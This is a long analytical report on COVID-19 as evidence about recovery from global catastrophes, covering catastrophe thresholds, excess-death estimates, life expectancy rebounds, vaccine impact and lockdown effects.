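# COVID-19 as evidence about humanity's capacity to recover from global catastrophes

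## What COVID-19 is evidence for, and the terms of the question

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. It appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019, spread to almost every country within months, and killed many millions of people over the next four years. No earlier worldwide disaster left such detailed records of deaths, economic output, and what governments did and when. People who study disasters large enough to end civilisation or the human species therefore use COVID-19 as evidence about how humanity would fare in one, but they draw opposite conclusions.

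The hopeful conclusion is that humanity withstood a severe shock and would withstand worse. In *The Ultimate Resource*, the infectious disease physician Amesh Adalja groups COVID-19 with the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and HIV, all of which the species survived. He points out that vaccinations began in less than a year, accompanied by antibody drugs, home tests and antivirals. He argues that nearly any infection would leave a substantial share of humanity alive to rebuild, because the human immune system adapts to almost any invader and people vary genetically (some resist HIV or malaria). He also argues that reasoning lets people build defences that evolution never gave them. He concludes that no fathomable disease could end the species, though he adds that complacency would be dangerous.

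The pessimistic reading is that humanity mishandled an easy test. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, did not think COVID-19 could plausibly threaten humanity's future. He was troubled that governments had not kept up their defences even though experts had predicted such an event. He argued that societies learn by trial and error, which works only while the last error is still a painful memory, and so fails for most once-in-a-century events. *Lessons from COVID-19*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that the World Bank had called a future pandemic inevitable, Britain's risk register had rated the danger high, and training exercises in several countries had exposed gaps that officials often did not fix. CSER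 also considers natural pandemics arguably among the global risks that societies are best prepared for. If so, the performance of governments is more worrying than the death toll, because it suggests that societies are even less ready for most other global risks.

### How large a disaster has to be

Both camps treat COVID-19 as part of a reference class, a set of past events that people use to estimate how likely or how bad a new event will be. Whether it counts as a global catastrophe depends on whose definition one uses.

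Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, define a global catastrophe loosely. They count an event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes unscathed, but not a major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Their example of an event that qualifies was an influenza pandemic, so COVID-19 is close to the case they had in mind. Some organisations set a much higher threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, which was about 780 million people in 2020.

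In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt uses two cut-offs, both well below 10% of humanity. He compiled wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from antiquity onwards, and found 85 that killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Only 17 meet his stricter cut-off of 1% of humanity killed in less than a decade.

How deaths are counted matters as much as where the line is drawn. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths for 2020 to 2023 and 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier trends. The larger figure is about 0.28% of humanity.

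| Threshold | Deaths needed in 2020 | By reported deaths (7.0 million) | By excess deaths (22.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 0.1% of humanity | 7.8 million | below | above |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 10 million deaths | 10 million | below | above |
| Steinhardt, 1% of humanity in under a decade | 78 million | below | below |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 10% of humanity | 780 million | below | below |

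This report uses *global catastrophe* to mean an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, unless a source uses a different threshold. The threshold is high because the question is about recovery from disasters worse than any in living memory. COVID-19 falls short of this threshold by a factor of about 35. In Steinhardt's list of strict catastrophes, only the Black Death (27% of humanity) and the Plague of Justinian (15%) meet it.

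An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom and Cirkovic stress that nobody recovers from one, so nobody can learn from it, and the trial and error that Ord describes is useless. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition. Greaves surveys the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including whether to judge an event after the fact or by the prospects it leaves at the time. If a catastrophe ruins the world but leaves survivors who might rebuild, it is existential after the fact only if they never do, whereas judged by its prospects it may already be existential on the day it happens, if the odds of rebuilding are poor enough.

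*Civilisational collapse* is the loss, across most of the world, of the institutions and industry that keep today's population alive. *Recovery* is the return to an earlier level of some chosen measure, which has to be specified each time because a country can regain its economic output while life expectancy still lags. After a collapse, the relevant measure would more likely be industrial technology, and whether it recovers is the difference between a terrible collapse and an existential catastrophe.

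### The reference class problem

Once the terms are defined, a forecaster must still choose which past events to count. Any event belongs to many classes with different track records, and the data alone do not determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it applies to every major interpretation of probability, including those that define probability as a degree of belief, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by defining probability as something other than frequency.

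The estimated chance that a disaster will kill at least 1% of humanity in the next ten years depends on which period is used to calculate it. Steinhardt counts 11 such disasters since 1500, or about 2% a year, which gives 18% over a decade. The last was the Second World War, so counting only the years since 1945 gives a raw frequency of zero over about eight decades. Both periods are defensible, because the longer one contains enough events to estimate a rate, while the shorter one, like the coming decade, has antibiotics, modern farming and nuclear weapons. Steinhardt expects the decline of famine to last but doubts that the decline of major war will. His estimate for disasters that kill 10% of humanity, 0.2% a year, is even less reliable, because none of the 11 killed more than 3.1% and the figure comes from extending a fitted curve.

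COVID-19 was too small to change either count, but it does change estimates for smaller pandemics. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) calculated a base rate of 33.5% for a natural pandemic within a decade (1 − (1 − 4/100)^10), using four cases in a hundred years: the influenzas of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Without COVID-19, the same formula gives 26%. Keeping COVID-19 and extending the window by a few years to include the 1918 influenza gives about 38%. The group's forecasters all gave estimates below the 33.5% base rate, ranging from 10% to 30%.

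The disagreement over what COVID-19 shows has the same structure. Adalja counts it among the plagues that humanity has survived, a class with a perfect record of survival, as we would expect, since nobody would be left to record an exception. CSER counts it among the dangers that experts foresaw and governments neglected, a class with a much worse record. Looking at a longer history doesn't resolve the difficulty. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, that hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction per year. He also cites Seth Baum's objection that the estimate leaves out how these hazards would interact with the fragile systems of a modern civilisation, like power grids, which early humans did not have.

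### Three layers of defence

A more useful approach is to ask which part of humanity's defences the pandemic tested. In January 2020, weeks before most governments took the new virus seriously, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided those defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience keeps humanity going once it is global. A threat has to get through all three to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so over some period is a product:

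p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. If it does, g is the probability that the catastrophe also gets past the response and becomes a global catastrophe. If that happens, e is the probability that it ends in extinction. In this scheme, a global catastrophe is an event severe enough that it might threaten the future of civilisation, with no minimum number of deaths.

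Suppose that for some engineered virus c is 0.5, g is 0.1 and e is 0.02 over the coming century. Then p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves p. Taking 0.05 off c lowers p by only a tenth, while taking 0.05 off g halves it, because g is smaller. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given budget. They also expect diminishing returns within each layer, so a large enough budget should be split among all three.

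Real forecasts allow a rough guess at e. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which subject experts and "superforecasters" with good records on short-range questions estimated the chances of disasters before 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives an e of about 0.3 for the experts and 0.11 for the superforecasters. These values deserve little weight because they are ratios of medians and combine AI and nuclear war with disease. Still, they differ almost threefold, even though both groups had just lived through more than two years of COVID-19.

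That is less surprising given where COVID-19 falls in the scheme. The virus got past the first layer and caused a catastrophe, but not a global catastrophe in the formula's sense, so the third layer was never tested. The pandemic therefore bears directly on g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class epidemics as cascading risks, in which the damage grows through many moderate steps. People get repeated chances to intervene, and because the growth is exponential, an early intervention can achieve far more than a late one. They also list factors that weaken a response, including poor cooperation between countries, a danger that is slow to become apparent, and events that move faster than institutions can. Researchers can look for all of these in the record of 2020.

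A standard rule for estimating g with no prior knowledge treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The estimate is one half before any evidence and one third after a single outbreak that stopped short. Counting all four of Samotsvety's pandemics, none of which threatened civilisation, lowers it to one sixth, so the result again depends on the choice of reference class. The rule also treats all pathogens as interchangeable and attributes the outcome entirely to the response, though the virus's low lethality may have mattered more.

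COVID-19 provides indirect evidence about e. Direct evidence would require observing whether a population that had lost most of its people and much of its industry could feed itself and rebuild. It would also require finding out whether the threat reached submarine crews, remote peoples and anyone in a shelter, or, in the case of agency risk, whether an intelligent actor was deliberately trying to reach them. During COVID-19, farms, power stations and governments kept working. Adalja's best evidence is the speed at which vaccines were developed and produced, which depended on laboratories and factories that a collapse would have taken away. This evidence supports a lower g for diseases of this kind, but he uses it to support a conclusion that also requires a low e.

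There are other reasons to think e is low for natural pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. Such a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. COVID-19 adds little to that argument, but it may have changed e by leaving the defences weaker or stronger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction where neither would alone, and ask researchers who study smaller disasters to check for lasting damage to each layer of defence.

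The first step in using the pandemic to judge humanity's capacity to recover is to measure the damage and how much of it people have undone. The next steps are to separate the effects of the response from those of the virus's mildness, and to check whether governments prepared for the next outbreak. It makes sense to extrapolate to deadlier pandemics only after these steps, and then to survivors rebuilding after a collapse. AI comes last, both as a threat that might not behave like a virus and as a risk that governments may or may not handle as they handled COVID-19.

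## Measuring the damage and how much of it was undone

To estimate excess deaths, analysts must first estimate how many people would have died without the pandemic, which nobody can observe. They fit a trend to a country's deaths from all causes over several earlier years and extend it forward to get the expected deaths, then subtract these from the deaths that occurred. Dividing the difference by the expected deaths gives the P-score, a percentage that allows comparison between countries of different sizes. For 2021, the World Health Organization estimates 10.4 million excess deaths worldwide and a P-score of 17.9%. That implies about 58 million expected deaths (10.4 million ÷ 0.179) and about 68.5 million actual deaths.

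WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains that excess deaths include people killed by the virus and people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed or because they avoided care. Deaths that the pandemic prevented lower the total. Lockdowns reduced influenza and road accidents, and a few countries had fewer deaths than expected as a result. WHO excludes deaths from wars and natural disasters where it can.

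Reported deaths are a much narrower count. They include a death only if a test or a doctor identified the disease and the country recorded it correctly. They make up less than a third of WHO's 22.1 million excess deaths. For each reported death, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine in 2023. WHO attributes much of the widening of this gap in 2021 to strained health care, and most of the widening after 2022 to countries giving up widespread testing. Reported deaths therefore make the pandemic appear almost over in 2023, a year with 3.3 million excess deaths. That is close to the 2020 toll, which is about 3.6 million based on WHO's P-score of 6.2%. Subtracting the other years from the total leaves about 4.8 million for 2022.

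### How firm the total is

WHO's 95% uncertainty interval for the four years runs from 20.6 to 23.6 million, which looks narrow given how many deaths go unregistered. Official registers captured about 60% of the world's deaths in 2015–19, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), a study from the Global Burden of Disease project. They captured nearly all deaths in rich countries but only 6.5% in sub-Saharan Africa. During the pandemic, more than 90% of high-income countries had usable figures for total deaths, compared with fewer than half of lower middle-income countries and no low-income countries.

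Modellers fill the gaps using data from countries with good records. WHO's model relates excess deaths to variables such as income, reported COVID-19 death rates, the share of tests that were positive and the strictness of government restrictions, then applies those relationships to countries without data. WHO concedes that these countries may differ systematically from the ones used to fit the model, for example in their health systems and the ages of their people. The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll* describes a separate machine-learning model that uses more than 100 indicators and has the same weakness. When the newspaper first built the model, it could find total deaths for only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people. Most of the 84 were rich or middle-income, and Turkmenistan had published no data at all.

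An uncertainty interval can't fully capture this problem, because it is calculated by assuming that the model's relationships hold everywhere. Comparing independent estimates is a better guide to how wrong the total might be. A March 2022 paper in *The Lancet* estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, as Medical Xpress reported in *Global death toll of COVID-19 pandemic may be more than three times...* (2022). WHO's 2026 figures imply about 14 million for the same two years. The difference of about 4 million is wider than WHO's interval for all four years.

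Part of the difference comes from timing, since WHO had four more years of data, and the rest comes from method. *Global COVID-19 deaths may be 3 times higher than recorded*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how the *Lancet* team used weekly or monthly deaths from 74 countries and 266 states and provinces. The team went back as far as 11 years to set its baseline and left out weeks with heat waves and similar anomalies. According to WHO, such estimates disagree mainly because they use different input data, calculations of expected deaths, statistical models and variables for countries without data.

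The baseline is less reliable in later years because analysts have to extend the pre-pandemic trend further. WHO's interval for excess deaths is about 7% either side of the central figure in 2021, but about 24% either side in 2023 (2.5 to 4.1 million). The total number of deaths in 2023 is also uncertain. WHO estimates 61 million and the GBD collaborators estimate 60.1 million, a difference of more than a quarter of that year's estimated excess.

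Once a disease has become established, statisticians must also decide what the baseline should mean. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Excess mortality methodology* defined expected deaths for 2020 to 2023 as those that would have occurred without a pandemic. The bureau has since changed both the question it asks and its method, and it warns readers to be careful when comparing the two series. Two countries can therefore publish figures for "excess deaths" that measure different things.

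Some of the people who died in 2021 were so frail that they would have died soon anyway. Demographers call this mortality displacement. Suppose a country expects 100,000 deaths a year and an epidemic kills 10,000 more people, of whom 4,000 would otherwise have died the following year. If nothing else changes, only 96,000 people die the next year. The country appears healthier than before the epidemic, though nobody's health has improved. Chen (2026) argues that analysts have to separate this temporary dip from real recovery. The dip is one reason not to treat a single year of low mortality as proof that a country has recovered.

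None of this uncertainty changes the order of magnitude of the death toll. Replacing WHO's figure for the first two years with the *Lancet* estimate raises the four-year total to about 26 million, or 0.34% of humanity. Using only reported deaths lowers the share to 0.09%, an error far larger than any difference between the modelled estimates.

### What share of humanity died, and at what ages

By WHO's count, COVID-19 killed 0.28% of humanity, so a catastrophe that killed a tenth would be about 35 times as deadly. With the *Lancet* team's higher figure for 2020 and 2021, the ratio is about 30. With reported deaths, it is about 110, which makes COVID-19 look like a much smaller test than it was.

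About 58 million people would have died in an ordinary year, so the pandemic added four or five months' worth of ordinary deaths over four years. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would add more than 13 years' worth.

Who dies matters as well as how many die. WHO estimates the age distribution of excess deaths as follows (rounding makes the percentages add up to slightly more than 100).

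| Age | Share of excess deaths | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 3% | 0.7 million |
| 25–44 | 10% | 2.2 million |
| 45–64 | 23% | 5.1 million |
| 65 and over | 65% | 14.4 million |

Excess death rates rose with age, most steeply among the very old. In 2021 the rate for men aged 85 and over was 3,305 per 100,000, more than ten times the rate for men in their late fifties. At most ages, men fared worse than women, and they made up 57% of the dead.

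The middle two rows matter most for the survival of institutions, because people aged 25 to 64 grow most of the food, run the power stations and staff the hospitals. They are about half of humanity, roughly 3.9 billion people, and about 7.3 million of them died over four years, or fewer than one in 500. Employers had far more trouble with sickness, quarantine and closures than with the permanent loss of staff. If the same number of deaths had been spread evenly across all ages, about 11 million people in this group would have died, and a disease that was especially deadly to young adults, as the 1918 influenza was, would have killed even more of them. Two pandemics with the same death toll can therefore do very different damage to a society's ability to keep working, and a forecast based only on the overall death rate of 0.28% would miss that difference.

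Age also distorts comparisons between countries. High-income countries had the highest crude excess death rate in 2020, and in 2021 they were level with lower middle-income countries at about 150 per 100,000. Much of this is because their populations are older. When WHO adjusts for age, the rates rise considerably in low-income and lower middle-income countries and fall in richer ones. Because poor countries have younger populations, their crude rates understate how dangerous the pandemic was for a person of a given age.

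### Whether life expectancy came back

Life expectancy at birth in a given year is the average number of years newborns would live if that year's death rates never changed. Because it depends only on that year's death rates, it falls sharply in an epidemic and rebounds almost automatically when the extra deaths stop. A rebound means that the living again face roughly the same risk of death as before, even if society hasn't recovered what it lost.

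Measured by life expectancy, the damage was large but brief. WHO puts global life expectancy at 73 years in 2019, 71 in 2021, which was its 2011 level, and 73 again in 2023. By 2023 women had fully regained their 2019 level of 76 years, while men were still slightly below theirs. Healthy life expectancy, which counts only years in good health, was still less than half a year below its 2019 level for both sexes.

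The GBD collaborators are a little more positive. They estimate that men's life expectancy fell from 71.4 years in 2019 to 69.3 in 2021 and reached 71.5 in 2023, which means men had recovered too. The disagreement matters little, since their interval for men in 2023, 71.2 to 71.8, includes values just below the 2019 estimate. Either way, global life expectancy had returned to its 2019 level or come within a few months of it.

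Many countries had not fully recovered by 2023, even though the world average had. Of the 204 countries and territories in the GBD study, 126 had age-adjusted death rates at or below their pre-pandemic level by then. Another 68 had recovered only in part, and ten had not recovered at all. The Americas lost about three years of life expectancy, more than any other region. In both the Americas and Europe, healthy life expectancy in 2023 was still almost a year below its pre-pandemic level. The simplest way to avoid missing these differences is to count the countries that have not returned to their pre-pandemic level.

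Low-income countries lost about one year of life expectancy and by 2023 stood a year above their 2019 level, whereas high-income and upper middle-income countries had not fully recovered. If these figures are right, richer countries did not recover faster. That is plausible, because life expectancy in poor countries was rising fast before 2020 and their populations are younger. However, nobody had usable totals of deaths in these poor countries during the pandemic, so the evidence is weakest for the countries that appear to have recovered best.

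### The old level or the old trend

Life expectancy had been rising for decades, so without the pandemic it would probably have been higher in 2023 than in 2019. Returning to the 2019 level is therefore a lenient test of recovery. The alternative is to test whether the world returned to its pre-pandemic trend.

In WHO's series, life expectancy rose from 67 years in 2000 to 73 in 2019, or about 0.32 years per year. Four more years at that pace would have brought it to roughly 74.3 in 2023. *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* (2024), from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas, gives WHO's earlier figures to one decimal place and reports a fall of 1.8 years after 2019 to 71.4, the level of 2012. Life expectancy had therefore risen by 1.8 years between 2012 and 2019, or about 0.26 a year, which is slower than the average pace since 2000.

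| Target for 2023 | Life expectancy needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 level | about 73 | under half a year |
| The 2012–2019 trend | about 74.2 | about 1 year |
| The 2000–2019 trend | about 74.3 | about 1.3 years |

The inputs are rounded, so the last column is accurate to a few tenths of a year at best, but that is enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from levels alone. Two years after the worst of the pandemic, life expectancy had almost returned to its earlier level, but the world was still about four years of progress behind the earlier trend and had not begun to catch up. Closing that gap would require life expectancy to rise faster than it did before 2020.

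This also explains how WHO's figures can show 3.3 million excess deaths in a year when life expectancy was nearly back to its 2019 level. Excess deaths are measured against a trend that includes the improvements expected after 2019, while life expectancy is compared with the 2019 level itself.

The right standard depends on the question. The old level is probably enough for judging whether societies can survive a shock and go on functioning. The old trend is the better test of lasting harm, but a shortfall against it also includes the effects of anything else that slowed progress. WHO reports that the decline in premature deaths from the main noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, had already slowed significantly from 2015, so some of the shortfall might have appeared without COVID-19. Later events could also widen it. WHO estimates that international aid for health was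 30–40% lower in 2025 than in 2023, the last year for which it has life expectancy figures.

### Output, poverty, schooling and lasting illness

World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, so it passed its 2019 level within two years. But in October 2023 the International Monetary Fund estimated that output was still more than 3% below what the Fund had projected before the pandemic. The average shortfall in low-income countries was over 6%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and higher food, fuel and borrowing costs caused part of these shortfalls, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from the pandemic's.

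Low-income countries did worst at regaining income, although they had done best at regaining life expectancy. The World Bank estimated that about 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty in 2020. By 2024 it judged that the extreme poverty rate had returned to about its pre-pandemic level worldwide, but not in low-income countries. Child nutrition responds more slowly to hardship. According to WHO, the share of children under five who are too short for their age fell from 26.4% in 2012 to 22.4% in 2020, then rose to 23.2% in 2024. This ended a long improvement, although the rise is small and has several possible causes.

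Schooling may take the longest to repair. In the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, the average mathematics score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, about three quarters of a year of learning. Reading fell by 10 points, but reading scores had started to slip before any school closed, so the pandemic may not explain all of that drop. Pupils who missed fractions don't automatically learn them when schools reopen, and the students tested in 2022 will be at work into the 2070s. If the loss persists, it will slightly lower output for decades, long after annual growth figures look normal.

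Lasting illness is the hardest harm to measure, and death counts leave it out. According to WHO's 2025 statistics, as reported by Africanews (2025), the anxiety and depression that accompanied the pandemic cut healthy life expectancy worldwide by six weeks. Separately, WHO has estimated that about six in every hundred infections lead to long COVID, in which symptoms such as fatigue and breathlessness persist for months. Estimates vary widely with the definition used and with whether a study includes people who were never ill enough to see a doctor. No worldwide data series shows how many people with long COVID have recovered.

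### What a rebound from a small shock can show

Life expectancy fell by two years and took two years to return. A fall of twenty years might take twenty to reverse, but only if the means of recovery survived in the same condition after the larger shock. During COVID-19 they did survive, with the workforce almost intact, the machinery undamaged, and governments able to borrow, import vaccines and wait for their neighbours to reopen.

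Such an extrapolation goes far beyond anything observed during COVID-19. In 2021, the worst year, deaths worldwide were about 18% above normal. In Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia and Mexico, excess deaths had passed half of a normal year's deaths by mid-2021, but those countries could still get help from others in better shape. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity over three years, deaths worldwide would average about 5.5 times the normal number, and no country could count on outside help. COVID-19 is good evidence that societies can regain their old levels of health and income after losing a few people in every thousand, most of them elderly.

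## Separating the response from the mildness of the virus

The death toll from COVID-19 was limited partly by the mildness of the virus and partly by how people responded. Only the response is evidence of humanity's capacity to recover. Separating the two requires an estimate of how many people would have died if nobody had reacted.

### The toll if nobody had reacted

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

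deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality rate

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimates the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, at 3.4 deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide between January 2020 and September 2021, with an uncertainty interval of 2.4 to 4.8. It also estimates 433 infections per 1,000 people over those months. Multiplying these two rates by a world population of 7.8 billion gives 11.5 million deaths. WHO's estimate of excess deaths for the same period is about 11.4 million if deaths in 2021 fell evenly through the year, so this calculation describes the real pandemic reasonably well.

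More people would have caught the virus if nobody had reacted. When each early case infects 2.5 others, an epidemic begins to shrink once 60% of people are immune (1 − 1/2.5). People continue to be infected after that point, so 60% is a low estimate of the share who would have caught it. *The global impact of COVID-19 and strategies for mitigation and suppression* (Imperial College London, March 2020) gives a high estimate of 7.0 billion infections within the year, or 90% of humanity, and 40 million deaths.

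| Case | Share infected | Infection fatality rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.24% | 11 million |
| Middle | 75% | 0.34% | 20 million |
| High | 90% | 0.48% | 34 million |
| Imperial College projection | 90% | 0.57% | 40 million |
| Actual excess deaths, 2020–2023 | – | – | 22 million |

The low case can't be right, because it has fewer people dying in an uncontrolled epidemic than died in the controlled one. Even the middle case falls slightly short of the actual toll. This is mostly because the fatality rate is too low for an uncontrolled epidemic. Bollyky and colleagues estimated it for a world that was already responding, where many hospitals still had room for patients and, from December 2020, vaccines protected a growing number of old people. The formula also counts only one infection per person, whereas many people caught the virus two or three times over four years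 as new variants appeared.

The Imperial projection may be too high, because it assumes no government measures and no spontaneous distancing, and people who see their neighbours dying tend to stay at home. It may also be too low for poorer countries, because the Imperial team took its severity figures from China and rich countries and warned that poorer ones might do worse. In one scenario, old people cut their contacts by 60% and everyone else by 40%. Deaths halved, but at the peak patients still needed 7 times as many critical-care beds as a typical high-income country had, and 25 times as many as a typical low-income country had.

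Even so, 40 million is good enough for a rough comparison of the two effects. A tenth of humanity is about 35 times the 22 million people COVID-19 killed, and nearly 20 times the toll of an uncontrolled epidemic with 40 million deaths. The virus's mildness therefore accounts for a factor of nearly 20, and the response for the remaining factor of 1.8 (40 ÷ 22). If overflowing hospitals had doubled the uncontrolled toll to 80 million, those factors would be about 10 and 3.6. Either way, the virus's mildness mattered more than the response. To kill a tenth of humanity while infecting 90% of it, the virus would have needed a fatality rate of about 11%.

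The response looks far better if one counts only the deaths in 2020. The Imperial team projected that strict suppression would leave 1.3 million dead in the first year if governments began it when weekly deaths reached 0.2 per 100,000 people, and 9.3 million if they waited until the rate reached 1.6. The actual figure for 2020, about 3.6 million, falls between the two. But another 18.5 million people died over the next three years, so some of the deaths that the response seemed to have prevented in 2020 were only postponed. The team had warned that suppression would have to continue in some form until vaccines or effective treatments arrived.

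### How the vaccines came so quickly

The first person to get a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial did so on 8 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The philosopher Toby Ord later called the improvement in speed amazing. He said vaccines usually took decades to develop, and recalled that experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years. He put the previous record at ten years, but the mumps vaccine of 1967 took about four. Several teams using quite different methods all developed COVID-19 vaccines in far less than four years.

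Much of the work behind the vaccines was done before those eleven months. From SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, both caused by related coronaviruses, researchers had learned to target the spike protein that these viruses use to enter cells. By 2017 a group working on MERS had found that changing two of the spike's amino acids holds it in the shape that the immune system most needs to recognise. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both used that change in their vaccines, which consist of messenger RNA (mRNA) that instructs the body's own cells to make the spike. These vaccines also relied on Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's discovery, published in 2005, of how to stop injected RNA from provoking inflammation. Oxford University had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the same carrier virus as its later COVID-19 vaccine.

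With all this in place, design was quick. The first volunteer received Moderna's candidate on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after researchers published the virus's genome. Testing and manufacture took most of the remaining time, and money shortened both. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and companies built up production while trials were still running. This was a real capacity, but only to finish a vaccine whose hardest problems researchers had already solved. It was also lucky that the two earlier outbreaks involved close relatives of the new virus.

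### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Estimates of the lives saved by vaccines differ about eightfold. The higher ones come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The researchers fitted the model to each country's deaths to estimate how readily the virus spread over time, apart from the effects of immunity. They then reran it without vaccines, keeping those estimates the same. Using reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021. Using excess deaths, they estimated 19.8 million, out of 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred that year without vaccines.

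John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and his colleagues estimated in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that vaccines averted far fewer deaths, 2.5 million in 2020–2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million under different assumptions, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. They estimated how many people died of COVID-19 and whether those people were vaccinated before infection, then compared the result with a modelled world without vaccines, one of the team told Medical Dialogues. The Washington Times (2025) reports one death averted for every 5,400 doses, while Watson and colleagues' higher figure works out at one for every 280.

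Two differences in method explain some of the gap. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths when they use excess deaths, and 14.4 million when they use reported deaths. In the excess-death estimate, 79% of the benefit came from directly protecting vaccinated people and the rest from reduced spread, which a tally like Ioannidis's largely leaves out. If the same share holds for reported deaths, direct protection accounts for about 11.4 million. That is still more than four times Ioannidis's figure, even though his covers three more years.

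The remainder depends on how many unvaccinated people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines as they did with them. But rich countries reopened in 2021 largely because they had vaccinated their old people. The model therefore includes a great many deaths among unvaccinated old people exposed to the virus in reopened countries. The team acknowledges this and explains that nobody can predict how governments would have acted without vaccines. The same assumption lowers the estimated benefit in places such as New Zealand, where strict controls left little infection for vaccines to prevent.

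Ioannidis has long argued that infection fatality rates are lower than most modellers assume, and a lower rate leaves fewer deaths for vaccines to avert. When Watson and colleagues assumed higher rates as a check, their estimate of deaths averted rose. Ioannidis dismissed the earliest estimates as "2021 speculations" in *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, a report carried by the European patients' organisation EATG.

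*Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* uses a model that separates the effect of vaccines from other changes in transmission, and estimates that vaccines averted more than 1.5 million deaths in 12 countries by mid-November 2021. That is already 60% of the 2.5 million that Ioannidis's team found for the whole world over a much longer period, so 2.5 million is probably too low. But 19.8 million is probably too high an estimate of how many more people would have died if vaccine research had failed, because governments would have kept more restrictions in place.

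The choice of estimate matters for Adalja's argument, which relies heavily on vaccines. Given WHO's figure of 22.1 million excess deaths, Ioannidis's estimate implies that vaccines cut the toll by about a tenth, while Watson's implies that they cut it by nearly half. Watson and colleagues also found that the benefit was unequal, with 66 deaths averted per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 per 10,000 in low-income ones. They estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of fully vaccinating 40% of those eligible by the end of 2021, which 96 countries and territories missed.

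### Distancing, closures and borders

Until vaccines arrived, people slowed the virus mainly by avoiding each other. It is hard to measure how much lockdowns contributed, because governments usually imposed them when infections were soaring and frightened people were already staying at home. If we simply compare infections before and after a lockdown, we attribute the effects of both the law and this voluntary caution to the law.

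In 2020, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, separated the effect of legal restrictions from that of voluntary caution by using phone-location data to compare American businesses in the same commuting area but under different local rules. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. This result covers shopping in one country in the first months of the pandemic, and it doesn't show that orders were useless elsewhere. Voluntary caution is also part of humanity's capacity to recover, so the distinction hardly matters here, though it matters a great deal for judging what governments can do.

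The best-known estimate of how many deaths resulted from delaying lockdown comes from Britain. On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) puts the reduction at 48% of first-wave deaths.

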